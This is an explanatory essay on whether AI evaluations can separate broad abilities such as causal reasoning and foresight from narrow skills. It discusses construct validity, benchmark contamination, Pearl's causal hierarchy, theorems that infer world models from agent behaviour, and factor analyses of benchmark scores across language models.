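# Whether AI evaluation can separate causal reasoning, foresight and other broad abilities from narrow skill

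## Broad ability, narrow skill and what a test can show

AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems to find out what they can do. Most of it relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a system. These scores are shaky evidence of more general abilities, such as reasoning about causes or looking ahead, though readers tend to treat them as such evidence. A system may do well because it has a *broad ability*, which helps with many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones, or because it has only a *narrow skill*, which is competence at one kind of task and need not carry over to others.

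Suppose two language models (the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) take the same quiz on cause and effect. It has 100 questions with four options each, and both models get 90 right. One question is whether banning ice cream would reduce drownings, given that ice cream sales and drownings rise in the same months. Model A answers "no" by working out that hot weather increases both and that a ban wouldn't change the weather. Model B was trained on dozens of textbooks that contain this example, and it reproduces the usual answer. If working out answers and recalling them are equally likely to produce a 90, the score gives no evidence about which one a model did.

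New questions might be better at distinguishing reasoning from recall. A question could put the ice cream kiosk on a raft in deep water, with swimmers drowning as they try to reach it, so that a ban would now save lives. Model A should change its answer, while Model B will still pick "no" if it has only the remembered answer. If A gets 88 out of 100 on questions like this and B gets 35, not far above the 25 expected from guessing, recall becomes a much better explanation of B's original 90 than reasoning. But new questions could also fail to show the difference, because B could have trained on so many trick versions of textbook riddles that it answers the raft question easily, yet is still very bad at finding the fault in a broken pump.

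### What it takes to measure reasoning

Causal reasoning is what psychologists call a *construct*, something that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a construct with a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the problems in a particular textbook. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct that its makers name. It matters because people usually want to know about the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics but don't much care how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark.

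Strictly speaking, validity is a property of the claims drawn from a test, not of the test itself. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Salaudeen and colleagues take the case of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Claiming that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert requires much more additional evidence than claiming that it can solve linear algebra problems from a textbook. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, makes the same point about a real case. When Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model, it reported a score of 87% on a benchmark called GPQA under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.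 Reuel objects that answering them need not involve reasoning, and that three subjects are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, briefly defines the main kinds of evidence for validity. *Content validity* is how well a test covers the ability it is meant to measure. A causal quiz has little of it if every question is about two things that rise together because of a third, since causal reasoning also includes predicting what an action will do and working out what went wrong. *Convergent validity* is agreement with other tests of the same construct. Models that do well on the quiz should also do well when they have to run experiments on a simulated machine to find out which lever moves which wheel. *Discriminant validity* is weaker agreement with tests of different constructs. If quiz scores agree as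 closely with vocabulary scores as with scores on the lever task, it is hard to justify attributing them to causal reasoning. *Predictive validity* is how well scores predict later performance, such as whether high scorers go on to find the causes of real software faults more often than low scorers do.

A test can have predictive validity even when people disagree about what it measures. If quiz scores reliably predict success at finding software faults, an employer can use them for that purpose without a theory of causal reasoning. But the employer cannot assume that the scores will also predict success in a very different job.

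### Contamination and the meanings of "held-out"

Model B's textbooks are a mild case of *contamination*, the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. The text developers collect from the web includes the benchmark's own files, as well as blog posts and teaching materials that repeat the questions or discuss their solutions. The sample questions and answers developers use to train models further contain items that closely resemble those on the test. Some developers also add test items to the training data on purpose.

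The problem was still serious in late 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four publicly available base models, which have been through only the first, general stage of training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, that were not in its input. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, together with the official solutions, and in one case copied a spelling mistake. ERNIE had the highest average of the four models over 20 benchmarks, at 85.2, but the lowest, at 68.6, once the researchers marked every leaked item wrong. Two of the other models lost less than two points.

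The corrected figure doesn't measure ability either. A model may well be able to solve a problem it has also memorised, so ERNIE's corrected HumanEval score of under 4% surely understates what it can do. But the researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question and the official answer both matched in full, so the correction missed reworded copies.

The standard defence is a *held-out* task, one that the model, and ideally its developers, have not seen before the test. But people use the term for at least three different things:

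- **New questions of a known type.** The model has practised on riddles about misleading correlations and now gets riddles that nobody has published.
- **A new type of task.** The model has practised on riddles and now has to flip switches in a simulated building to find out which one controls which light.
- **A task that the developers did not anticipate either.** Nobody at the company knew that a test with switches was coming, so nobody could prepare practice material for it.

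Unanticipated tasks are scarce because a type of task stops being new soon after it becomes public. A developer can generate thousands of switch puzzles, train a model on them, and truthfully say that the training data contained no test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this benchmaxxing and distinguishes it from leaks of actual test items.

Experimental evidence suggests that new questions of a known type are a weaker check of broad ability than they look. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that were worded differently from a test item but equivalent in substance, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python programming. Standard filters caught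 almost none of them. The team then trained Olmo 3 on copies or rewordings of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by about as much on the half the model had not trained on.

On a different test of detective stories, accuracy didn't change. The researchers call this shallow generalization, meaning that what the model learned applied beyond the particular items but not beyond the benchmark. The detective test is an imperfect comparison because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it throughout, and a test that is too hard can hide a modest improvement. This doesn't affect the result on the untouched half of MuSR, where fresh questions of a familiar type would have made the model look like a better reasoner in general.

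### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a more radical remedy. He argued that the field kept measuring skill at particular tasks, when intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a series of puzzle tests built on this idea, still gives much the same reason: skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and experience, so a developer with unlimited training data can give a system any level of skill.

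Practice can raise a test score without producing the broad ability the test is meant to measure. Suppose a type of riddle has a million plausible variants. If a developer writes out 900,000 of them with their answers, a program that only stores the list will score about 90% on a random draw without any causal reasoning. Real models store examples less crudely and can fill gaps between similar ones, so they need even fewer examples to reach the same score. Past a certain amount of practice, the score mostly reflects how thoroughly the practice covered the test.

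Chollet's definition therefore adjusts for what a system started with. Over a stated range of tasks, it gives a system more credit the more the test situations differ from those in training, and less credit the more prior knowledge and experience the system had. If one system reaches 90% on an unfamiliar puzzle after three examples and another needs three million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more efficient. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, questions whether such a broad everyday notion as intelligence comes down to efficiency, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. The definition is also hard to apply to commercial models, because computing their efficiency requires knowing what went into their training, and outsiders mostly don't know that.

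### Causal questions, planning and forecasting

"Causal reasoning" covers questions of quite different difficulty, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts into three levels. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, illustrates the levels with the example of aspirin and a headache.

At the level of *association*, someone only observes. People who have just taken aspirin are probably more likely to have a headache than people who haven't, because headaches lead people to take aspirin. In symbols this is P(y|x), the probability of y given x. At the level of *intervention*, someone acts, and the question is whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. Pearl writes this as P(y|do(x)), where "do" means setting x from outside rather than observing it. The two levels can give opposite results, since aspirin is associated with having a headache but also relieves it.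 A *counterfactual* question is about a particular past case, such as whether my headache would have gone away even if I hadn't taken the aspirin.

Even a perfect experiment may not show whether a patient who took aspirin and recovered would have recovered without it. Suppose a coin decides who gets aspirin, and half of each group feels better within the hour. Aspirin could have no effect, with half of all headaches passing by themselves, or it could cure every headache that would have lasted and prolong every headache that would have passed. Both explanations fit the same results, but the patient's headache would have gone anyway under the first and stayed under the second. Choosing between them requires a *structural causal model*, a set of variables with a rule for how each is produced by its causes. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations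 of Causal Inference* that, for almost all such models, data from one level of the hierarchy do not settle the questions at the levels above.

Some philosophers doubt that the levels are so distinct. Tim Maudlin objects that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, and *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) calls Pearl's technical reply interesting but not a solid enough defence. The levels are still useful in testing for labelling what a question is about, but they don't show how a model got its answer. Language models train on text full of reports of experiments and of people wondering what would have happened otherwise, so a model may answer a counterfactual question correctly because it has read the answer.

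*Foresight*, the anticipation of future states, takes two forms. In *planning*, a system chooses a series of actions by anticipating where each will lead, as a traveller does when working out which trains will get her to Vienna by noon. In *forecasting*, it estimates the likelihood of an event it doesn't influence, such as a rail strike next month. Planning nearly always involves questions of intervention, because the planner has to know what its actions will change. Forecasting can often rely on association alone, so someone who knows nothing about air pressure can still predict rain from a falling barometer. A good forecaster therefore isn't necessarily a good planner, and evaluators interested in both abilities have to test each one.

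### Why failure does not prove absence

Bad scores deserve some suspicion, as good ones do. Since the linguist Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, researchers on the mind have distinguished *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, what someone does with it on a given occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) illustrate the gap with two students, one who cheats and passes without knowing the material and another who knows it but fails out of nerves. They argue that researchers testing language models worry a good deal about models that pass without the competence and much less about models that have it and fail.

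A model can have an ability and still fail a test of it. Sometimes the test makes an extra demand unrelated to the ability. For example, one can test a model's grasp of grammar by asking it which of two sentences is better, or by checking which one it assigns the higher probability, and models often do better on the second test. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, argue that such demands lower the scores of weaker models most, much as they do with young children. In other cases the model has too little room to compute, and it solves the same problem when allowed to write out more intermediate steps. Small networks that have already learned a general method for a type of addition may also keep making errors until memorised answers stop interfering. Other failures come from the form of the input. Models have miscounted the letters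 in "strawberry", but they receive text in chunks of several letters, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares the mistake to a problem of perception.

With enough ingenuity, one could excuse any failure in this way, and then no result would count against a model. Researchers can check such an excuse by removing the supposed obstacle and testing again. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which humans beat language models at complicated nested sentences. The humans had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better. If they had still failed, the case that they lacked the ability would have been much stronger.

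### Three meanings of "separable"

Whether a broad ability is separable from a narrow skill, or from another broad ability, depends on what "separable" means.

Two abilities are *separable in definition* if we can say what it would mean to have one without the other. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends mapping a construct's relations to other constructs and to observable tasks before writing a test, and suggests starting from a leading theory of human abilities. In that theory, reasoning is a broad capability made up of narrower tasks, including planning. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether a test separates planning from reasoning.

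Two abilities are *separable in measurement* if some models score high on the first and low on the second. Even clearly defined abilities can fail to be separable in this way. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 53 models rank on dozens of benchmarks. They found that rankings on reasoning tests often agree with rankings on knowledge tests as closely as they agree with rankings on other reasoning tests. Knowing and reasoning are different abilities, but larger models may tend to be better at both, which would make the rankings agree.

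Two abilities are *separable in mechanism* if different processes inside the model produce them, so that an engineer could disable one and leave the other intact. Freiesleben notes that researchers who study the insides of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as adding numbers, and not for anything as broad as reasoning. Abilities that are separable in one sense may not be separable in another. For example, entirely separate processes could produce two abilities that still improve together in every model on the market, because every developer trains for both.

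## Formal and philosophical arguments about general ability

A test shows what a system does, but claims about broad ability are mostly about why it does it. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent machines need no internal representation of their surroundings, because they can look at the world and react. Others hold that some kinds of success are impossible without such a representation. If they are right, a tester who sees that success can infer the representation without examining the machine's internals. Since 2024 several researchers have proved theorems of this type, though under assumptions that no real test fully meets.

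### Adapting to changes in the environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent which adapts well to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities.

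The proof finds the point at which an agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a program decides each morning whether a farmer should cut hay. Cutting earns one point if the day stays dry and loses one if it rains, while waiting earns nothing, so the program should cut whenever the chance of rain is below 50%. A tester tells the program that, with probability q, a plane will seed the clouds and guarantee rain, and that otherwise the weather will be left alone. If the program stops cutting once q passes 37.5%, its choices are consistent with a 20% chance of rain on an ordinary day, because the total chance of rain is then 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

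The tester can now check whether the program distinguishes causes from correlations. Suppose somebody turns the barometer's needle to "storm" by hand, and the program is told. If it still switches at 37.5%, its choices are consistent with the needle having no effect on rain. If the air pressure itself has dropped, and low pressure doubles the chance of rain to 40%, the program should switch at about 17%. A program that had only learned that low readings go with rain would wrongly treat the turned needle as a sign of rain. Richens and Everitt show that, with enough such announcements, a tester can use the switching points to recover the whole causal model of everything that influences the payoff, including variables the program never observes.

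The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent does well under every change that sets, shifts or swaps the values of a variable regardless of the other variables, and under every random mixture of such changes.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes the theorem stronger, since an agent that copes with unannounced changes could also cope with announced ones.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines the payoff, just as cutting hay doesn't affect the weather.
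- The best decision depends on the state of the environment. If cutting always paid, the program could ignore the weather altogether.

Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average, and so doesn't affect the best choice. Perfect decisions are enough to recover the exact model, but slightly worse ones give an approximate model that may leave out weak causal links.

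The first assumption is by far the most demanding. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment, and has to make good decisions there without trial and error. A doctor who can do this for one treatment has shown some causal knowledge. The theorem covers only a doctor who could do it for every possible change to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes still implies partial causal knowledge, but they didn't prove it.

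### Goals that take many steps

The hay theorem doesn't cover agents whose actions change their situation, so it leaves out most planning. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study such agents in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent stays in one environment and receives many different goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and in each state every action has a fixed probability P of leading to any given next state. A *world model* is a set of estimates of these probabilities, which one can use to predict the result of an action in a given state.

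A simple goal is to reach some state, either immediately or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals, and the number of goals in the sequence is its *depth*, n. For every goal up to depth n, an agent with *failure rate* d must have at least (1 − d) times the best possible agent's chance of success. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with d = 0.1 must reach it at least 72% of the time.

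Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes and closes again after each one. The robot must choose a green or red button, then push the door ten times. If it pressed green, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. Pressing a button commits the robot, so the tester only has to watch which one it chooses.

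When k is 6, the best choice is red, because the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times. When k is 7, the best choice is green, because the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times. A perfect robot therefore switches at 7 out of 10, which gives the tester an estimate of 0.7. A robot with d = 0.1 must switch at the same point, because at both values of k the worse choice is too much less likely to succeed than the better one. A robot with d = 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is less precise.

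Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, since there is one sub-goal for the button and two for each push. Longer goals allow more pushes and a finer estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is never more than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

With P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, this limit is about 0.75 at n = 2, which is useless because an estimate of a 50% chance can't be wrong by more than 0.5. At n = 101 the limit is about 0.075, so the estimate must lie between roughly 0.43 and 0.57. Greater depth can also offset weaker performance. An agent with d = 0.9 has a guaranteed success of only a tenth of the best possible, but at n = 901 it gives the same limit of about 0.075.

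The probabilities of rare events are harder to estimate. If P is 0.01, the limit on the error at n = 101 and d = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so an agent could meet the standard and still act as if an accident with a 1% chance never happens.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The procedure still worked fairly well. For the agents with the most training, its average error was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.031 at depth 200. But these agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can find an existing model, not that agents designed without one acquire one.

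### Why one-step success proves less

Richens and colleagues prove that no such inference is possible for agents that are optimal only for immediate outcomes. Suppose the robot has a single move to open the door. It needs to know only that pushing works at least as well as pulling, so it would do the same thing whether pushing works 90% of the time and pulling 80%, or pushing 2% and pulling 1%. The proof uses the extreme case in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so even perfect behaviour is compatible with any value of any one transition probability.

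Near-optimal performance on long and varied goals implies a world model, but a perfect score on tasks that need only the best next move does not. A multiple-choice question looks more like a one-move task, because a model can get it right by ranking four options correctly without any idea of how likely each one is. This is only an analogy, since the theorem is about agents that move between states and not about exam questions. A low score on long tasks does not show that an agent lacks a world model, because the agent may have a good one and plan badly with it.

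The two theorems also imply different amounts of causal knowledge. A planner that knows low barometer readings and low pressure always occur together can predict the next day's weather without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know that only if somebody turns the needle by hand. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. An evaluator testing causal reasoning therefore has to change how the environment works as well as the agent's goals.

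### How far the theorems reach

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the exact state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided that the agent's failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would have a failure rate of at most one half, and its choices would reveal nothing. The result also holds with simpler goals, such as a choice between the door opening several times in a row and staying shut several times in a row.

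Cifuentes points out that the extension, oddly, applies even to a robot that sees nothing, because success depends on what happens to the door, not on whether the robot can tell. After pressing the right button, such a robot can do as well as possible by moving at random, so only its first choice requires reasoning. If the goals depended on what the robot observes, it could act optimally without knowing the underlying world.

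A guarantee that covers every goal is also hard to meet. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a broad class of imperfect agents will exceed any fixed failure rate below 100% on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can compound in this way, since an agent that is 99% as good as possible at each of 500 successive steps is less than 1% as good as possible over the whole series. They propose certifying an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, starting with the steps a task depends on. In online shopping, these might be logging in, choosing the right version of an item and submitting the order. But their procedure needs the true probability of each transition as an input, so it can't certify an agent in an environment that the testers don't understand.

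*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only good *average* performance over a stated set of tests, which is closer to ordinary testing. Its results are "selection theorems", which show that success on certain tasks selects for agents with a certain internal structure. One theorem concerns memory. Suppose a robot stands in front of a closed door, and the right bet on whether it will open depends on whether somebody locked it earlier. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases must do badly in one of them, so a robot that does well in both must be keeping track of whether the door was locked.

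Nayebi also shows that the form of a question limits what a tester can learn from the answer. A bet on whether an event will happen reveals only whether the agent treats it as more or less likely than 50%. To estimate the agent's probability, the tester must offer a choice between that bet and lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05. But even if the agent's choices reveal exactly what each action does, counterfactual questions generally remain unanswered, as they did in the aspirin experiment.

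Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, regard the either-or goals as unnatural and study the opposite extreme, an agent that maximises a single reward over time. They calculate how much an observer who knows nothing about the environment would learn from seeing the optimal *policy*, the rule that assigns an action to each state. This amount equals the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, it is about 46 bits, the information in 46 coin tosses. A full world model of the same environment contains 1,900 independent probabilities. Perfect skill at one task therefore carries some information about the world, but only a small part of what a general agent would need.

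None of this shows that an agent *uses* the information in its policy, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have proved only that the information is there. Their proof needs good performance on only a small set of goals for each transition. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. With 50 either-or goals for each, a table of 100,000 opening moves, plus directions for getting from any state to any other, would meet the proof's requirement. A tester could build a world model by extracting accurate transition probabilities from the table, but the table itself would be a huge collection of narrow skills and would contain no method for working out what to do about a goal it didn't list.

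A table of this kind becomes impractical when the tester can pick any goal. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. An agent that does well on unpredictable goals from this range almost certainly has a more compact method. But that inference depends on limited storage and on the tester's ability to choose goals the agent can't predict, rather than on the theorem.

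### Breadth without a hidden trait

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators don't need to settle what lies behind performance. They distinguish three assumptions that people tend to run together when they call a model intelligent, and define each by what an evaluator would measure:

- *Generality* is a model's expected performance over a whole range of tasks, given how likely each task is to come up.
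- *Stability* is its combined performance on a fixed selection of tasks, which the evaluator assumes will remain representative.
- *Realism* is the assumption that its performance on every task comes from one underlying property, which each task draws on in its own way. Mathematically, the property is a list of numbers, and each task has a rule for turning the list into a score.

Dhar and colleagues accept generality and reject the other two. They imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot on all three sports, and it learns to play them all. The second decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and never finds it, because the sports make incompatible demands.

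The story makes breadth look like a sensible aim, but it is a weak argument against realism. A list of three numbers, one for each sport, would satisfy the definition of an underlying property, so such a property trivially exists for any finite set of tasks. The interesting claim is that a *short* list predicts performance on many tasks, and a thought experiment can't settle that. Realism and generality also aren't rival measurements, because the two definitions give the same number if an underlying property produces a model's scores.

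Dhar and colleagues make a better argument, that two models with the same average score can differ in generality. Suppose both solve 50% of a test, but one solves all the easy problems and none of the hard ones, while the other solves half of each. The first will do much worse if the next test is harder. Dhar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to plot success against difficulty, and they count a model as more general if its successes are mostly on easier problems and its success rate then drops sharply. They argue that once evaluators have this curve, positing a hidden intelligence adds nothing.

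They also extend a result from learning theory to show that testing on more tasks gives a tighter guarantee about performance on new ones. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so 16 tasks give a guarantee about four times as tight as one task does. But the guarantee covers only new tasks from the same pool, so a test made up of 16 riddles gives no guarantee about tasks involving pumps.

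### Against a single scale

The difficulty curve requires tasks to be ordered by how difficult they are for the system under test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give reasons to doubt that human judgments of what is easy and hard can supply that order. They expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman ability in some areas with poor ability in others, and deep insight with mistakes that hardly any human would make.

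Chilson and Schwitzgebel mainly argue against the idea that all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. They understand general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There are countless goals and environments, so a single score requires deciding how much each one counts, and they see no non-arbitrary way to do that. Suppose system A scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in handling objects, while system B scores 60 and 70. A leads by 78.5 to 63 if mathematics counts for 70% of the total, but B leads by 67 to 56.5 if it counts for 30%.

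Using humans as the standard for general intelligence is still arbitrary. People are good at language, poor at mental arithmetic and unable to navigate by echolocation, so a test of general intelligence based on dolphins' abilities could be one that every human would fail.

If AI is strange in this sense, even a very capable system will sometimes fail at something that looks obvious, and the failure alone doesn't show that its general ability is poor. Success on an IQ test doesn't show broad ability either. People who do well on such tests may tend to do well at other things too, but that doesn't mean language models, which already score above the human average, will do the same.

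The argument still allows some comparisons. A system that beats another at every task comes out ahead under any weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

### The case for an underlying ability

Someone who believes in real underlying abilities can accept all this and give up the single scale, but they should still insist that the cause of a score matters for predicting the next one. Two robots could have identical success rates on every goal in a test, even though one relies on the table of 100,000 opening moves and the other plans with a model of its environment. They are equally general on the tested range. If they are then given a goal that the test didn't include, the robot with the model can work out a plan, while the one with the table has nothing to look up. An evaluator who considers only the scores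 has no reason to expect this difference.

Richens and Everitt make this point formally. They prove that, in their setting, an accurate causal model is enough, without further data, to find the best decision for any objective that depends on the model's variables. They sum up their position as "No competence without understanding", where understanding means having learned a causal model.

Dhar and colleagues could reply that the range of tasks should have included the new goal from the start. That is good advice when evaluators know what a system will have to do. But people mostly appeal to broad ability when they don't know, so they need some reason to expect performance to carry over.

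Nayebi's theorems also give the realist some support. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither tracks distinctions the tests don't require, then under some further conditions their memories must divide up situations in the same way, apart from the labels. An ability that requires the same internal structure in different systems is more than a summary of their scores. But the structure depends on the tests, since an agent need not distinguish situations that no test treats differently. The theorems are therefore better evidence for particular abilities, such as predicting the effects of actions in a given environment, than for one general intelligence behind them.

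A believer in general intelligence would need another kind of evidence, such as scores on very different tasks that correlate across many models. If the correlations were strong enough, almost any weighting of the tasks would rank the models in nearly the same order.

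## Correlations between benchmark scores across many models

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single general intelligence, g, to explain this. Researchers now look for the same pattern in language models. They collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks and calculate how few numbers per model would reproduce most of those scores.

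### How one number can summarise several scores

Suppose four models take three tests and get these percentages:

| Model | Algebra | History | Causal quiz | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 25 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| L | 35 | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| M | 55 | 65 | 60 | 60 |
| N | 85 | 75 | 80 | 80 |

If we replace every score with the model's average, no score changes by more than five points. *Principal component analysis* summarizes scores like this systematically, by finding the weighted sum of the tests that accounts for as much as possible of the *variance*, a measure of how much the scores differ between models. Here the best weights are equal, so the first component ranks the models by their averages. The squared differences between the scores and their test averages add up to 6,200. They would add up to 6,000 if every model scored exactly its own average on each test, so the first component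 accounts for 97% of the variance. A second component, the difference between algebra and history, accounts for the other 3%.

*Factor analysis* is a related method that assumes hidden variables, called factors, behind the scores. With one factor, the assumption is that

score = loading × factor + remainder,

where the *loading* is a number for how strongly the test responds to the factor. Kearns explains the main difference between the methods. Factor analysis allows each test a remainder of its own, for quirks such as confusingly worded instructions, while principal component analysis treats all the variance as something the components should explain.

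With either method, researchers choose a name for each factor by looking at which tests have high loadings on it. In the invented table, the causal quiz score happens to equal the average, so "causal reasoning" would be as justified a name for the first component as "general ability".

### From three factors to one

In the first study of this kind on language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors. They labelled these comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning, which accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The labels fit only loosely, since two tasks meant to test deductive reasoning had fairly weak loadings on the reasoning factor, while a task about spotting toxic comments had a strong one. The statistical fit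 was also poor, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models. Two closely related OpenAI models account for nearly four fifths of the spread in reasoning scores, so this factor mostly separates those two from the other 27.

Studies with more models have found one dominant dimension. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with nearly 3,900 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They expected the 12 tests to form four groups taken from a theory of human intelligence, including reasoning about unfamiliar problems and knowledge of particular subjects. But the four-group model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading did fit, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. The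 average correlation between two tests was 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests.

Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrow selection may have made the general factor look stronger than it is. They also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence (solving new problems) or only achievement (what a model has already learned). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that a similar factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks.

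Some of this agreement comes from progress over time. Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations. Krakauer (2026) tried to remove this effect in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. For 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. After Krakauer subtracted the scores predicted by a linear trend in release date, the figure was still 77%.

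The "fall" in the title is a drop in the first component's share, from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers starting to specialise. This explanation is plausible, but each figure is based on seven models, and no second component was statistically significant.

Krakauer also argues that improving one ability weakens others. Once the first component is subtracted, scores in school arithmetic and on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, have a correlation of −0.80. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. In the invented table, subtracting each model's average leaves +5 in one subject and −5 in the other. This makes algebra and history perfectly negatively correlated, even though no model got worse at history by getting better at algebra. With five tests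 of almost equal weight, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, which alone pushes the average correlation to about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A coding benchmark therefore ranks models almost as a mathematics benchmark does, which makes it hard to show that either measures something the other doesn't. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations, because nearly any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019.

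### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this agreement to combine dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope s:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve as its capability rises. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27%, one with 140 should score 50%, and one with 160 should score 88%. With a steeper slope, scores go from near zero to near perfect over a smaller range of capability.

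A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match all the known scores, so nobody sets the difficulties by hand. This allows comparisons between models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new one took only a hard test, and a third took both. The third model's two scores indicate how much harder the hard test is, and so how far apart the other two models are.

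Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model in its index. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between values are meaningful. A known weakness of the index is that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which can raise a model's value above what its abilities justify.

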